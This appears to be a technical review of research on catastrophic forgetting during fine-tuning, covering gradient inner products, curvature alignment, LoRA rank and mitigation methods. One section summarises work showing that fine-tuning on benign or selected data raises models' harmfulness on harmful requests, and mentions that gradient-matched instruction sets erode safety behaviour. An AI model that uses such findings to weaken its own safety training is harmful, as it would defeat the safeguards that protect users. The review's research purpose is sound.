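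In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that adapters trained on different tasks overlapped substantially, and that in many cases an earlier adapter could represent a later task. They compared the adapters' own subspaces rather than gradient subspaces, but the result is a reason not to assume that different tasks are naturally orthogonal.

Separate adapters for each task produced no forgetting. Steele counts this as a successful prediction because the tasks are then perfectly orthogonal, but the fitted law gives the most forgetting at 90 degrees. The result is also guaranteed by the setup, since training a new adapter leaves the old one unchanged.

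### The same angle with opposite outcomes

In *RA-LoRA*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sin² bound, stating that forgetting is at most C·sin²θ₁. Here C is a constant and θ₁ is the principal angle between the new task's gradient subspace and the subspace of the earlier adapters.

Such a bound cannot hold for ordinary training unless the tasks are compatible. Suppose a model has one weight w, the old loss is ½(w − 1)² and the new loss is ½(w + 1)². Both gradient subspaces are the whole line, so the angle between them is zero. But training on the new loss moves w from 1 to −1, which raises the old loss from 0 to 2.

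The bound is more plausible for RA-LoRA's own updates. When the angle is below a threshold, the method removes the part of each gradient that lies in the earlier adapters' subspace. If each subspace is a single line, the remainder has length ‖g_new‖sin θ₁, so the second-order damage is proportional to sin²θ₁. A small angle then causes little damage because little of the update remains, which could also slow learning. Above the threshold, RA-LoRA adds a small new adapter.

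On a sequence of five instruction-tuning tasks with T5-large, RA-LoRA averaged 75.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for O-LoRA and 41.9% for ordinary sequential LoRA. This supports the method as a whole, but comparing final accuracies doesn't test whether forgetting follows sin²θ₁.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) provides a controlled test of the relation between tasks in a much simpler system, using simulated networks of 40 nodes connected by resistors. Two nodes receive input voltages, a third gives the output, and gradient descent adjusts how easily each connection carries current. In the old task, the output should be 1 for inputs (1, 0) and 0 for inputs (0, 1). The new task changes these targets to a and 1 − a, so a = 1 repeats the old task and a = 0 reverses it.

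At a = 1 the two gradients pointed the same way, and the old loss stayed the same or fell slightly. At a = 0 they pointed in opposite directions, and forgetting was greatest. The principal angle between the gradients is zero in both cases, so a formula that uses only this angle can't distinguish the best outcome from the worst. A formula that uses the cosine can, because the cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

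Ibrahim also tried 20 random pairs of targets on each of ten networks, along with five fixed pairs. The starting gradient cosine correlated with forgetting at −0.691, in the direction the first-order term implies. The difference between the two new targets, which can be computed without gradients, correlated at −0.935. The cosine accounts for about 48% of the variance in forgetting, and the target difference for about 87%. The cosine may have been less predictive partly because it varied widely for compromise tasks, where one of the gradients can be very small.

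Forgetting also increased with more training. Reversing the targets raised the old loss by an average of 0.205 with 300 steps on each task and 0.779 with 3,000 steps. The final new-task loss was 0.195 with 300 steps and 0.013 with 3,000. The reversed task's gradients opposed the old task's gradients throughout training on the old task, so the starting cosine cannot explain the difference in forgetting.

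These experiments are good evidence that sign and training length matter. The strength of the correlations may not carry over to language models, because every pair of tasks used the same two inputs and differed only in the answers.

### Adapter rank

Early evidence suggested that a higher rank means more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA kept more of the original model's knowledge than full fine-tuning but improved less on the new task, according to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Steele reports that the 2024 study also found that forgetting increased with LoRA's rank during instruction tuning.

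Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found instead that forgetting with LoRA fell steadily as the rank rose. They trained vision transformers to recognise birds, types of land use, natural scenes and sports, one task after another. They suggest that different tasks have to share a few directions at low rank, while a higher rank gives each task room to use its own.

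They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and three other low-rank designs. PiSSA trains the largest singular components of the pretrained weights, LoRETTA builds its updates from small tensors, and WeGeFT restricts updates to the subspace spanned by the pretrained weights. Each cell gives average forgetting in percentage points, then final accuracy in percent.

| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
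|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.4 / 92.7 | 6.9 / 93.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 14.9 / 86.8 | 2.3 / 96.7 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.9 / 81.3 | 23.4 / 80.7 |
| LoRETTA | 7.2 / 92.7 | 3.4 / 95.5 |
| WeGeFT | 7.5 / 92.3 | 2.9 / 96.0 |

LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning on the smaller model but only a third as much on the larger one. A shortage of directions doesn't explain this reversal, or why LoRETTA and WeGeFT, with less than a fifth of LoRA's trainable parameters, forgot less than LoRA on the smaller model. The methods used different learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.01, which Ahmad and colleagues chose by average accuracy over the sequence. Their listed settings omit LoRA's scaling factor s. If s shrank as the rank rose, that could account for part of the fall in forgetting.

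Steele argues that rank has little effect when tasks have large angles between them. On the synthetic tasks, forgetting varied by only 0.8% across ranks 1 to 32. (This figure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.) On the real benchmarks it varied by 10–19%, with three ranks tested on each:

| Benchmark | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR100 | 8.6% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
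| GLUE | 8.8% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

The coefficient of variation understates these differences. On Split-CIFAR100, forgetting was 57% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. That gap is about three standard errors, given the reported spread over five random seeds, so it is probably not just noise.

To reconcile this with the 2024 result, Steele proposes that the effective rank is the smaller of the adapter's rank and c/(1 − cos θ), where c is a constant. Rank would then matter for similar tasks but not for very different ones. In support, the paper reports a correlation of 0.68 between rank and forgetting at small angles and 0.12 at large angles.

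This evidence is weak. The reported transition between the two regimes is at about 38 degrees, but all the angles on both benchmarks were at least 45 degrees, and the paper doesn't identify the tasks in the small-angle group. When Steele pooled all the data, the correlation was −0.578. Pooling two groups with positive correlations can produce a negative correlation only if their average ranks differ, so the comparison between small and large angles is partly a comparison between ranks. The proposal also doesn't account for the steady fall in forgetting that Ahmad and colleagues observed.

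An adapter can use far fewer directions than its nominal rank allows. Steele measured an average effective rank of 1.3 in the gradients of rank-16 adapters. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) measured the accumulated weight change instead and found an effective rank of 361 for rank-896 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

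Sawada and Goyal then added a term to the training loss that rewards more even singular values. This comes closer to testing the effect of the number of directions used, because the nominal rank stays fixed and the term doesn't directly reward smaller updates, although their size may still change. They trained on a mixture of mathematics, Hausa instructions and Czech–English translation, and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The added term reduced Wikipedia perplexity from 19.6 with ordinary LoRA to 14.65. Perplexity on the training mixture also improved, from 4.77 to 4.53, so the reduction in forgetting did not come from learning less of the training data.

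In the same comparison, three very restrictive designs, VeRA, SVF and TinyLoRA, had even lower Wikipedia perplexities of 13.0 to 13.2. But their perplexities on the training mixture were 9.7 to 11.5, about twice that of ordinary LoRA, so their low forgetting came largely from learning less.

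## Measurements of the first-order term against curvature

Inner products, angles and ranks all leave out the curvature of the old loss, which can raise that loss even when the old and new gradients are aligned. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the forgetting each term of the Taylor expansion explains.

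### Both terms against the measured rise

They trained networks from scratch on an old task and then on a new one, using stochastic gradient descent and nothing to prevent forgetting. They used three kinds of task pair:

- A ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a small MLP-Mixer (an image model built from fully connected layers) learned ten of the image classes in CIFAR-100, then another ten.
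- The transformer and the Mixer learned ten image classes, then the sentiment of written film reviews.
- Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, learned handwritten digits, then the same digits after a random rotation had mixed all 784 pixel values.

The old loss rose sharply early in the new training. The second-order term accounted for much of this rise, especially at the very start, and higher-order terms accounted for the rest. The first-order term accounted for little of it and sometimes predicted that the old loss would fall. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

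The theory predicts a small first-order term for an old task trained nearly to a minimum. The wrong sign may come from weight decay. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights, training on the old task converges to a point where the gradient of the old loss alone is −λθ rather than zero. The first-order term for a weight change Δθ is then −λ⟨θ, Δθ⟩, which is negative if the new task makes the weights grow.

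The expansion keeps the old task's gradient fixed at its value at the end of old training. The measurements are therefore good evidence that a gradient computed once, before new training, predicts forgetting poorly for a well-learned task. They don't show that inner products fail to explain forgetting step by step, because recomputing the gradient before every step can account for most of a rise in loss that a fixed gradient misses, as in the earlier ten-step example.

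### Updates that follow the sharpest directions

Each eigenvector of the old loss's Hessian H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. In trained networks only a few eigenvalues are large. Peng and colleagues measure how far an update favours these sharp directions by

α(H, Δθ) = n·ΔθᵀHΔθ / (tr(H)·‖Δθ‖²),

where n is the number of parameters and tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. This is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions, so a random update has an α of about 1. In the earlier two-parameter example, with L_old = ½(x² + 25y²), the curvature along the step was 20.2 and the average is 13, so α is about 1.55.

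At a minimum of the old loss, forgetting then splits into three factors:

ΔL_old ≈ ½ · α(H, Δθ) · ‖Δθ‖² · E[ξᵀHξ].

Here ξ is a random vector with expected squared length 1. The last factor equals tr(H)/n and measures how sensitive the old loss is to random perturbation. In the example, the product is ½·1.55·0.0125·13 ≈ 0.126, the same second-order term as before. The formula only rewrites that term to separate alignment from the size of the update and the overall sharpness of the old loss.

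In the experiments, α was on the order of 1,000, so training on the new task caused roughly a thousand times as much second-order forgetting as random updates of the same length. On the first step, nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. If those directions were equally sharp and accounted for all the curvature, α would be only about 170, so the update is probably concentrated along the very sharpest of them.

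Alignment stayed high throughout the 80 steps Peng and colleagues tracked, and it rose at first when both tasks used images. They conjecture that repeated gradient steps act like power iteration, which turns a vector toward a matrix's top eigenvector. But their formula adds the Hessian's effect to the gradient, whereas a descent step subtracts it. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent shrinks the gradient along a direction of curvature λ whenever ηλ is between 0 and 2, so the conjecture is unlikely to explain the rise at ordinary learning rates.

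### Low-rank weights as a shared funnel

Similar data could make the new task disturb what the old task relies on, but it can't fully explain the alignment. The alignment also appeared when networks moved from images to text and when they learned randomly rotated digits, and it was stronger in deeper linear networks trained on the same data. Peng and colleagues look for the cause in the weights carried over from the old task.

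In a linear network, let P be the product of the matrices above a given layer and Q the product of those below it. The new loss's gradient for that layer is PᵀEQᵀ, where E combines the new task's errors with its inputs. A change ΔW in the layer changes the old outputs by P·ΔW·Q·X_old, where X_old contains the old inputs. P and Q therefore filter both the new gradient and the old loss's sensitivity to ΔW. If old training has left P and Q with only a few large singular values, the new updates and the old loss's sharp directions lie in the same small subspace.

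For example, suppose the upper layer of a two-layer network passes one of 100 hidden units at strength 1 and the other 99 at strength 0.1. If the new task's errors are equal on all outputs, about half of the squared length of the lower layer's gradient comes from the strong unit's weights. The old loss has 100 times as much curvature along those weights as along any other unit's. If the old inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, α for this layer is about 26, even though the new data don't favor the strong unit.

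For deep linear networks, Peng and colleagues prove that α on the first step is at least about n/(2dR), where d is the number of inputs and R is an effective rank of the correlation between the old inputs and outputs. R falls as depth increases. For 784 inputs and ten classes, R is at most 10, so the bound is at least 78 with two layers and 392 with ten. The measured alignment also fell as the rank rose in networks with two or more layers, but not in single-layer networks.

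The single-layer comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because Peng and colleagues whitened the old digits, making the input features uncorrelated and equal in variance. With squared error, a single linear layer then has the same curvature in every direction, so its α is 1 whatever the new task is. With ordinary data, a single layer could also show alignment if the two tasks shared strong input directions.

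The theory assumes that the new data are a random rotation of the old data, and it covers only the first step of linear networks. The experiments used small networks without pretraining or LoRA. At the start of a LoRA run, the random matrix A changes which input directions an update can use, but the later layers still filter the gradient for B. So part of the funnel would remain, though its strength in a pretrained language model is an open question.

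### Removing the alignment

Gradient projection methods remove the strongest directions of the old inputs from each layer's update. Removing every old input direction would keep the layer's outputs on old data unchanged, but the methods leave the weaker ones in so that the layer can still learn. These methods lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100.

Peng and colleagues add a second projection, called backGP, on the output side. It finds the main directions of the old losses' gradients with respect to each layer's outputs and removes these from the update too. They tested backGP with three existing projection methods on CIFAR-100, split into 10 and 20 tasks, and on TinyImageNet, split into 25. All the runs below also used a penalty that helps networks keep learning new tasks. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks, with forgetting in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

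| Projection method | Forgetting without backGP | Forgetting with backGP | Final accuracy without backGP | Final accuracy with backGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 9.4 | 1.1 | 77.9 | 83.4 |
| GPM | 12.5 | 0.4 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| SGP | 5.1 | 1.2 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

backGP lowered accuracy on each task immediately after training by about two points on average, so it slightly impaired new learning. In the runs that Peng and colleagues analysed in detail, it reduced α without shrinking the updates or flattening the old loss, which supports the view that it works through alignment. However, a layer's old gradient is built from old inputs and old output gradients, so backGP also removes first-order interference. Its success alone therefore can't show that curvature caused the forgetting.

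### A curvature penalty for LoRA

LaLoRA, a method by Sliwa and colleagues, makes movement in sharp directions costly instead of forbidding it. Before fine-tuning, it estimates the curvature h_i of the old loss for each adapter parameter φ_i. It then adds to the new loss the penalty

(λ/2) Σ h_i(φ_i − φ_i⁰)²,

where φ_i⁰ is the parameter's starting value and λ sets the strength. This is a Laplace approximation, which treats the old loss as quadratic around the starting weights.

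Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems with rank-16 adapters. The original pretraining data were unavailable, so they used three benchmarks of common sense and science to represent the old abilities and estimated curvature from one batch of each. They compared LaLoRA with a uniform penalty, which treats every parameter as equally important. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

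| Method | Old abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Uniform penalty, tuned for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Uniform penalty, tuned for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

With settings tuned for retention, the penalty that used curvature estimates kept most of the benefit of the uniform penalty while reducing mathematics performance much less. With settings tuned for learning, the two penalties performed almost equally, and the differences were well within the variation between seeds. Curvature information therefore seems to help mainly when the penalty is strong enough to restrict learning.

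LaLoRA barely changed the 10% of parameters with the highest estimated curvature, and learned the new task mostly by changing parameters with lower curvature. It also worked with a crude curvature estimate. Estimating curvature on data from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, and a more detailed estimate that included interactions between parameters brought no improvement.

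LaLoRA calls its estimate curvature, but the estimate is also closely connected to the first-order term. Each h_i is a sum of squared old-task gradients, one from each of the three batches. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the first-order change in the loss on any of these batches is at most the number of parameters times Σ h_i(φ_i − φ_i⁰)². The penalty therefore limits the first-order term as well as the curvature term, and LaLoRA's results can't show which of the two mattered. The penalty also ignores signs, so it discourages updates equally whether they would improve or damage the old abilities.

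LoRA usually starts with B at zero, where A has no gradient, so a curvature estimate made there puts no penalty on A. All the protection against forgetting comes from restricting B.

### Updates that start out orthogonal

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can become harmful even if its first updates avoid the sensitive directions. They start with a random update of length η, which raises the old loss by η²tr(F)/(2n) on average. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian of the old loss under their assumption that the original model already gives the ideal answers. This is the case of α = 1, in which the old loss of a model with billions of parameters would rise very little.

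Real updates are not random, and their direction changes during training. Let ε be the new gradient's initial overlap with the sensitive directions, and let γ be the rate at which the new loss's curvature turns the path toward them, both weighted by sharpness. After a short time t, the path has moved at least γt²/2 − εt in those directions, minus terms of order t³. The path therefore soon enters the sensitive directions even if ε is zero, and a projection based only on the starting weights would not prevent this.

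The law that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴, described earlier, does not follow from this movement. The proof squares the movement to get a term in t⁴ but then subtracts a remainder of order t³, which can be larger when t is small. In the earlier example, the old loss was ½·25y², the new loss was x + xy, and the damage was about 25t⁴/8. Changing the old loss to ½·25(y − x²/2)² leaves its starting gradient and curvature unchanged, along with the training path, and all the conditions of the theorem still hold. But the old loss is now lowest along a curve that bends the same way as the path, so the damage is only about 25t⁸/128. By t = 0.5 the old loss has risen by 0.0008, compared with 0.20 in the original example.

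An appendix addresses this kind of case by adding the condition that the path must turn toward the sensitive directions faster than those directions rotate, but the result still has the t³ remainder. Losing the initial orthogonality therefore does not guarantee harm.

Springer and colleagues tested the overlap score ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is twice the second-order term, instead of measuring γ. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and computed the score from the weight changes after fine-tuning. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

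| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
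| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the bad-advice and explicitly harmful datasets than for the benign ones. But it did not clearly flag a set of instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. An earlier team had selected these from an ordinary instruction dataset by gradient matching, so a first-order method found a danger that the curvature score missed. Fine-tuning on mathematics also made Qwen3 almost as harmful as fine-tuning on risky financial advice did, yet Springer and colleagues report much lower overlap for the benign datasets as a group.

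With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce strong new directions, which make sensitivities measured on the original model less relevant. Even where the score works, it combines alignment with the size of the update, so a high value may only reflect a large weight change. Computing the score also requires the final weight change, so it can't predict harmfulness before training.

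### When each term should dominate

Curvature overtakes the inner product at the distance given earlier as the limit for a safe step, with the smoothness constant L replaced by the curvature along the update, α·tr(H)/n. If φ is the angle between the update and the old gradient, that distance is

D = 2‖g_old‖·|cos φ| / (α·tr(H)/n).

The inner product dominates up to a crossover distance, beyond which curvature dominates. Other things being equal, an α of 1,000 makes this crossover distance a thousand times shorter than it would be for a random update.

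The first-order term should therefore dominate for single updates or short stretches of training, when the old task still has a substantial gradient. This fits the finding by Ruscio and colleagues that the term explained most of the large single-step increases they could analyse. Curvature should dominate when the old task is close to a minimum and forgetting is predicted over a long run without recomputing the gradient, as in the experiments with deep networks.

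Which term is larger also depends on whether the old loss is an average or the loss on a single fact. For a question with two possible answers, where the model gives the correct one probability p, a change of δ in the margin changes the loss by −(1 − p)δ to first order and ½p(1 − p)δ² to second order. The first-order term is larger in magnitude until the margin has moved by 2/p, which is about 2.2 at p = 0.9.

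Suppose the model answers two such questions with p = 0.9, and training raises one margin by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. The first-order changes in loss are −0.05 and +0.05, which cancel in the average. The second-order changes are both about +0.011, so curvature accounts for nearly all of the rise in average loss. For each question separately, the first-order term is more than four times as large as the second-order term and correctly predicts which answer becomes less secure. This assumes that the second-order effect on the margin is small, which becomes less likely as the weights move further.

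## Measurements on single examples in language models

If the first-order term matters most for individual questions, the inner product should help predict which questions a model will stop answering correctly. Yang and colleagues tested this with the five Qwen and Llama models and four multiple-choice benchmarks mentioned earlier. Each model answered between 1,096 and 1,555 questions per benchmark. They called the questions a model got right "mastered" and trained all of its weights on the ones it got wrong, using plain gradient descent for 25 passes through the data. They counted a mastered question as forgotten if the model got it wrong after training.

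### The most and least negative inner products

For each mastered question, Yang and colleagues calculated the inner product between its gradient and the gradient on the new questions. Among the questions with negative inner products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. The models forgot more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the most negative third and 1.4% of the least negative third. In nine combinations, the model forgot none of the least negative third.

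This comparison leaves out the middle third and every question with a positive inner product. Subtracting the two thirds from the reported totals gives the percentage of these remaining questions that each model forgot. Each cell below lists the percentage forgotten in the most negative third, among the remaining questions, and in the least negative third, in that order. MedQA contains medical exam questions, ARC-C contains school science questions, and CSQA contains common-sense questions.

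| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.9 / 14.8 / 1.4 | 62.8 / 54.8 / 20.6 | 23.2 / 4.0 / 1.0 | 38.1 / 17.7 / 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.9 / 2.3 / 0 | 54.6 / 21.5 / 0 | 56.4 / 23.0 / 2.0 | 31.5 / 6.6 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 / 16.1 / 0.9 | 46.0 / 18.8 / 1.2 | 5.1 / 0.4 / 0 | 13.7 / 2.5 / 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.6 / 2.5 / 0 | 42.2 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 42.5 / 6.6 | 100 / 35.3 / 10.1 |
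| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 / 4.0 / 0 | 12.6 / 15.9 / 11.1 | 25.9 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 13.6 / 0.3 / 0 |

Llama-3.2-3B on MedQA is the clear exception, as it forgot almost the same share of both thirds and slightly more of the remaining questions. In the other 19 combinations, the models forgot less of the remaining questions than of the most negative third, so leaving them out did not create the trend. But the totals combine the middle third with the questions that have positive inner products, which should become more secure according to the first-order theory.

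The sign predicted forgetting poorly, and almost all the useful information was in the inner product's magnitude. The sizes of the thirds imply that about 94% of all mastered questions had negative inner products, yet the models forgot only 17%.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are also weak evidence about knowledge. The model answered only 25% to 28% of the questions correctly on MMLU, MedQA and ARC-C, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Much of its forgetting may therefore reflect a shift in the kind of letter preference described earlier.

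### Interference and weakly held answers

Yang and colleagues conclude that strongly negative gradient similarity, their term for the inner product, drives forgetting. But uncertain answers tend to have longer gradients, and therefore inner products of larger magnitude, so the models may simply have forgotten the answers they were least certain of.

In the earlier two-option example, the loss changed by −(1 − p) times the change in margin, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Suppose two questions have identical margin gradients, so that training lowers both margins equally fast, but p is 0.99 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The second question's inner product is 45 times larger. The margins start at about 4.6 and 0.2, so after training has lowered both by 1, the model still answers the first question correctly but gets the second wrong.

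The inner product ranks these two questions correctly, even though the new data interfere equally with both. The starting margin would give the same ranking without any gradients. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates interference from starting margin in a heuristic analysis, where a model forgets a fact when interference in favour of a competing answer exceeds the fact's starting margin.

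A better test would compare mastered questions with nearly equal starting margins and the same correct letter, including those with positive inner products. If the models still forgot more of the questions with more negative inner products, a weak hold could not explain the difference. If the relation disappeared, it would be the better explanation. The same data would show whether the inner product improves on a ranking by margin alone. (Su and Zhang use a similar score, based on margins from a trial run, as a baseline.)

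### Freezing the conflicting parameters

Yang and colleagues call a parameter conflicting if its term in the inner product is negative and collaborative if its term is positive. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, the positive terms add up to +692 and the negative terms to −1,851, for a total of −1,159.

In the Qwen models, 47% to 58% of parameters were conflicting, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated gradients. In the Llama models, the share was 54% to 76%. The total was negative for Qwen2.5-3B on CSQA even though only 47% of parameters were conflicting, because their terms were larger on average.

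The collaborative and conflicting labels also change during training. After training on one benchmark, the number of collaborative parameters for that benchmark fell by 8% to 12%, while the number for each of the others rose by 9% to 24%. So a conflicting parameter does not permanently store old knowledge.

Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL), the method Yang and colleagues propose, freezes the conflicting parameters and updates the rest. Every remaining term in the inner product is then zero or positive, so to first order the average loss on the mastered questions cannot rise. When CPL used all the mastered questions to compute the signs, the models forgot none of them on any of the four benchmarks. The models also learned at least as many new questions as with ordinary fine-tuning.

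In a harder test, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on all four benchmarks together. The model learned about 95% of the new questions with either method, but ordinary fine-tuning made it forget 91.7% of the mastered ones, while CPL caused no forgetting. CPL also prevented all forgetting with momentum, Adam and AdamW, for which it takes the signs from the actual update rather than the new gradient.

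However, these tests measure forgetting on the same questions that CPL uses to choose its updates. Updating only collaborative parameters also lowers the loss on those questions, much as rehearsing them would. A fairer experiment used about half of the mastered questions to compute the signs and the other half to measure forgetting. The table compares CPL with ordinary fine-tuning and with replay of the first half, all on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each cell gives the percentage of held-out mastered questions forgotten, then the percentage of new questions learned.

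| Method | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.0 / 26.3 | 50.4 / 29.5 | 10.4 / 32.1 | 22.8 / 31.6 |
| Replay | 14.4 / 23.2 | 20.4 / 17.6 | 3.0 / 26.5 | 6.8 / 25.7 |
| CPL | 10.9 / 26.4 | 11.6 / 34.5 | 1.9 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 54.0 |

CPL no longer prevented forgetting completely, but it reduced forgetting by 58% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned more with it than with replay. CPL also reduced forgetting without eliminating it when Yang and colleagues reworded the questions. They computed the signs with two prompt formats and tested the model with two others, and it forgot 98 mastered MMLU questions with CPL, compared with 263 with ordinary fine-tuning.

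Yang and colleagues also compared CPL with two gradient-projection methods, OGD and A-GEM, which they describe as making each update orthogonal to the old gradient. With all mastered questions available, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot at most six questions per benchmark with either method, compared with 88 to 264 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with CPL taught 25% to 75% more new questions than A-GEM because it keeps the helpful part of the update, and it took 16.5% less time per pass through the data.

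The projection results are better evidence than CPL's about what causes forgetting, because projection removes the gradient conflict without deliberately lowering the loss on old questions. Slower learning can't explain these results on every benchmark. On CSQA, the model learned 84 new questions with OGD and forgot one it had mastered, while with ordinary fine-tuning it learned 86 and forgot 163. First-order interference therefore probably caused most of the forgetting in these runs. Interference alone doesn't determine which questions a model will forget, though, since the same interference can change an answer the model only slightly prefers and leave a strongly preferred one intact.

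In an appendix, Yang and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B with rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention layers. Compared with full fine-tuning, the model learned almost exactly as many new questions and forgot 705 mastered questions across the four benchmarks, up from 703. This supports the earlier suggestion that LoRA often forgets less because it learns less. They didn't rank questions by adapter inner products or apply CPL to the adapters, so the ranking and freezing results cover only full fine-tuning.

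### Forecasts from logit changes

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, looked for a way to predict forgetting that takes less computation and is easier to interpret than gradient inner products. They corrected one wrong answer at a time in BART0 and FLAN-T5, two instruction-tuned language models, and checked which examples from earlier training the model now got wrong. These were usually 1% to 10% of the examples it had answered correctly before.

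In one case, after FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods was corrected, the model wrongly decided that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. On the research question, the correction had lowered the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) of "duplicates" and "not" by 3.78 and 3.38, although neither word was a likely answer there. On the weight-loss example, the logits of the same words fell by 0.40 and 0.26. The correct answer, "duplicates", had led by only 0.07, so the 0.14 difference between the two drops was enough to put "not" ahead.

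The neural tangent kernel explains this transfer. The old example's logits change by K_old,new K_new,new⁻¹ times the change in the new example's logits, as in the earlier formula for a linearised network but without weight decay. If only the model's output layer is trained, the kernel depends on inner products between the examples' final hidden representations, which take little compute. If other layers are trained too, the exact kernel takes a great deal of compute.

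Jin and Ren compared four methods of forecasting which old examples a model forgets when it is corrected on a new one. The first used the output-layer kernel, and the second learned how logit changes transfer between examples. The third combined a learned similarity between the old and new examples with how often earlier corrections had made the model forget the old one. The fourth and simplest used only that frequency, regardless of the new example. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of forecasts of forgetting that were correct with the share of forgotten examples found.

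| Forecast | BART0, output layer | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer kernel | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Learned logit transfer | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Learned similarity and past frequency | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Past frequency only | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |

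The kernel forecast worked well only when it covered all the parameters being trained. Its low scores under LoRA and full fine-tuning are therefore not evidence against the full gradient inner product, which Jin and Ren did not test here.

On FLAN-T5 Large with LoRA, past frequency did surprisingly well, scoring within five points of the best forecast without using any information about the new example. When the new examples came from unfamiliar tasks, the best forecast on BART0 scored 50.1% with past frequency and 34.9% without it. Some examples seem to be easily forgotten whatever the model learns next, as one would expect if their margins were small.

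### Forgetting patterns across many tasks

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, compared gradient inner products directly with forgetting. They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMo-1B on each of 85 tasks separately and measured how much the loss rose on each of about 140,000 excerpts from the model's pretraining data. They then correlated this rise with several forecasts across all pairs of tasks and excerpts.

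The negative inner product between the two starting gradients had a correlation of only 0.061 with forgetting. For the inner product between an excerpt's starting gradient and the actual weight change, the correlation was −0.003. Text similarity also correlated weakly with forgetting, at −0.049 when measured by word overlap and 0.021 when measured with the model's own representations.

The near-zero correlation for the actual weight change is surprising, because that inner product is the first-order term in the change in loss over the whole run. The old gradients may have changed during the run, which usually lasted 1,000 steps. Measurement noise may also have played a part, because Jin and Ren compressed the gradients and weight changes with random projections to save storage. A projection to 10,000 dimensions, for example, would add an error of about 0.01 to the cosine between two nearly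 orthogonal vectors, which could hide a small signal. The correlations are therefore strong evidence against forecasts that use compressed inner products, but weaker evidence against forecasts that use exact ones.

These results probably also differ from Yang and colleagues' because of the data. Yang and colleagues took their old and new questions from the same benchmark, with the same answer format, so a shift in the model's preference for certain answer letters could affect many of them. They also compared extreme groups and counted wrong answers, which makes weakly held answers stand out. Jin and Ren compared long pretraining excerpts with a wide range of tasks and measured continuous changes in loss.

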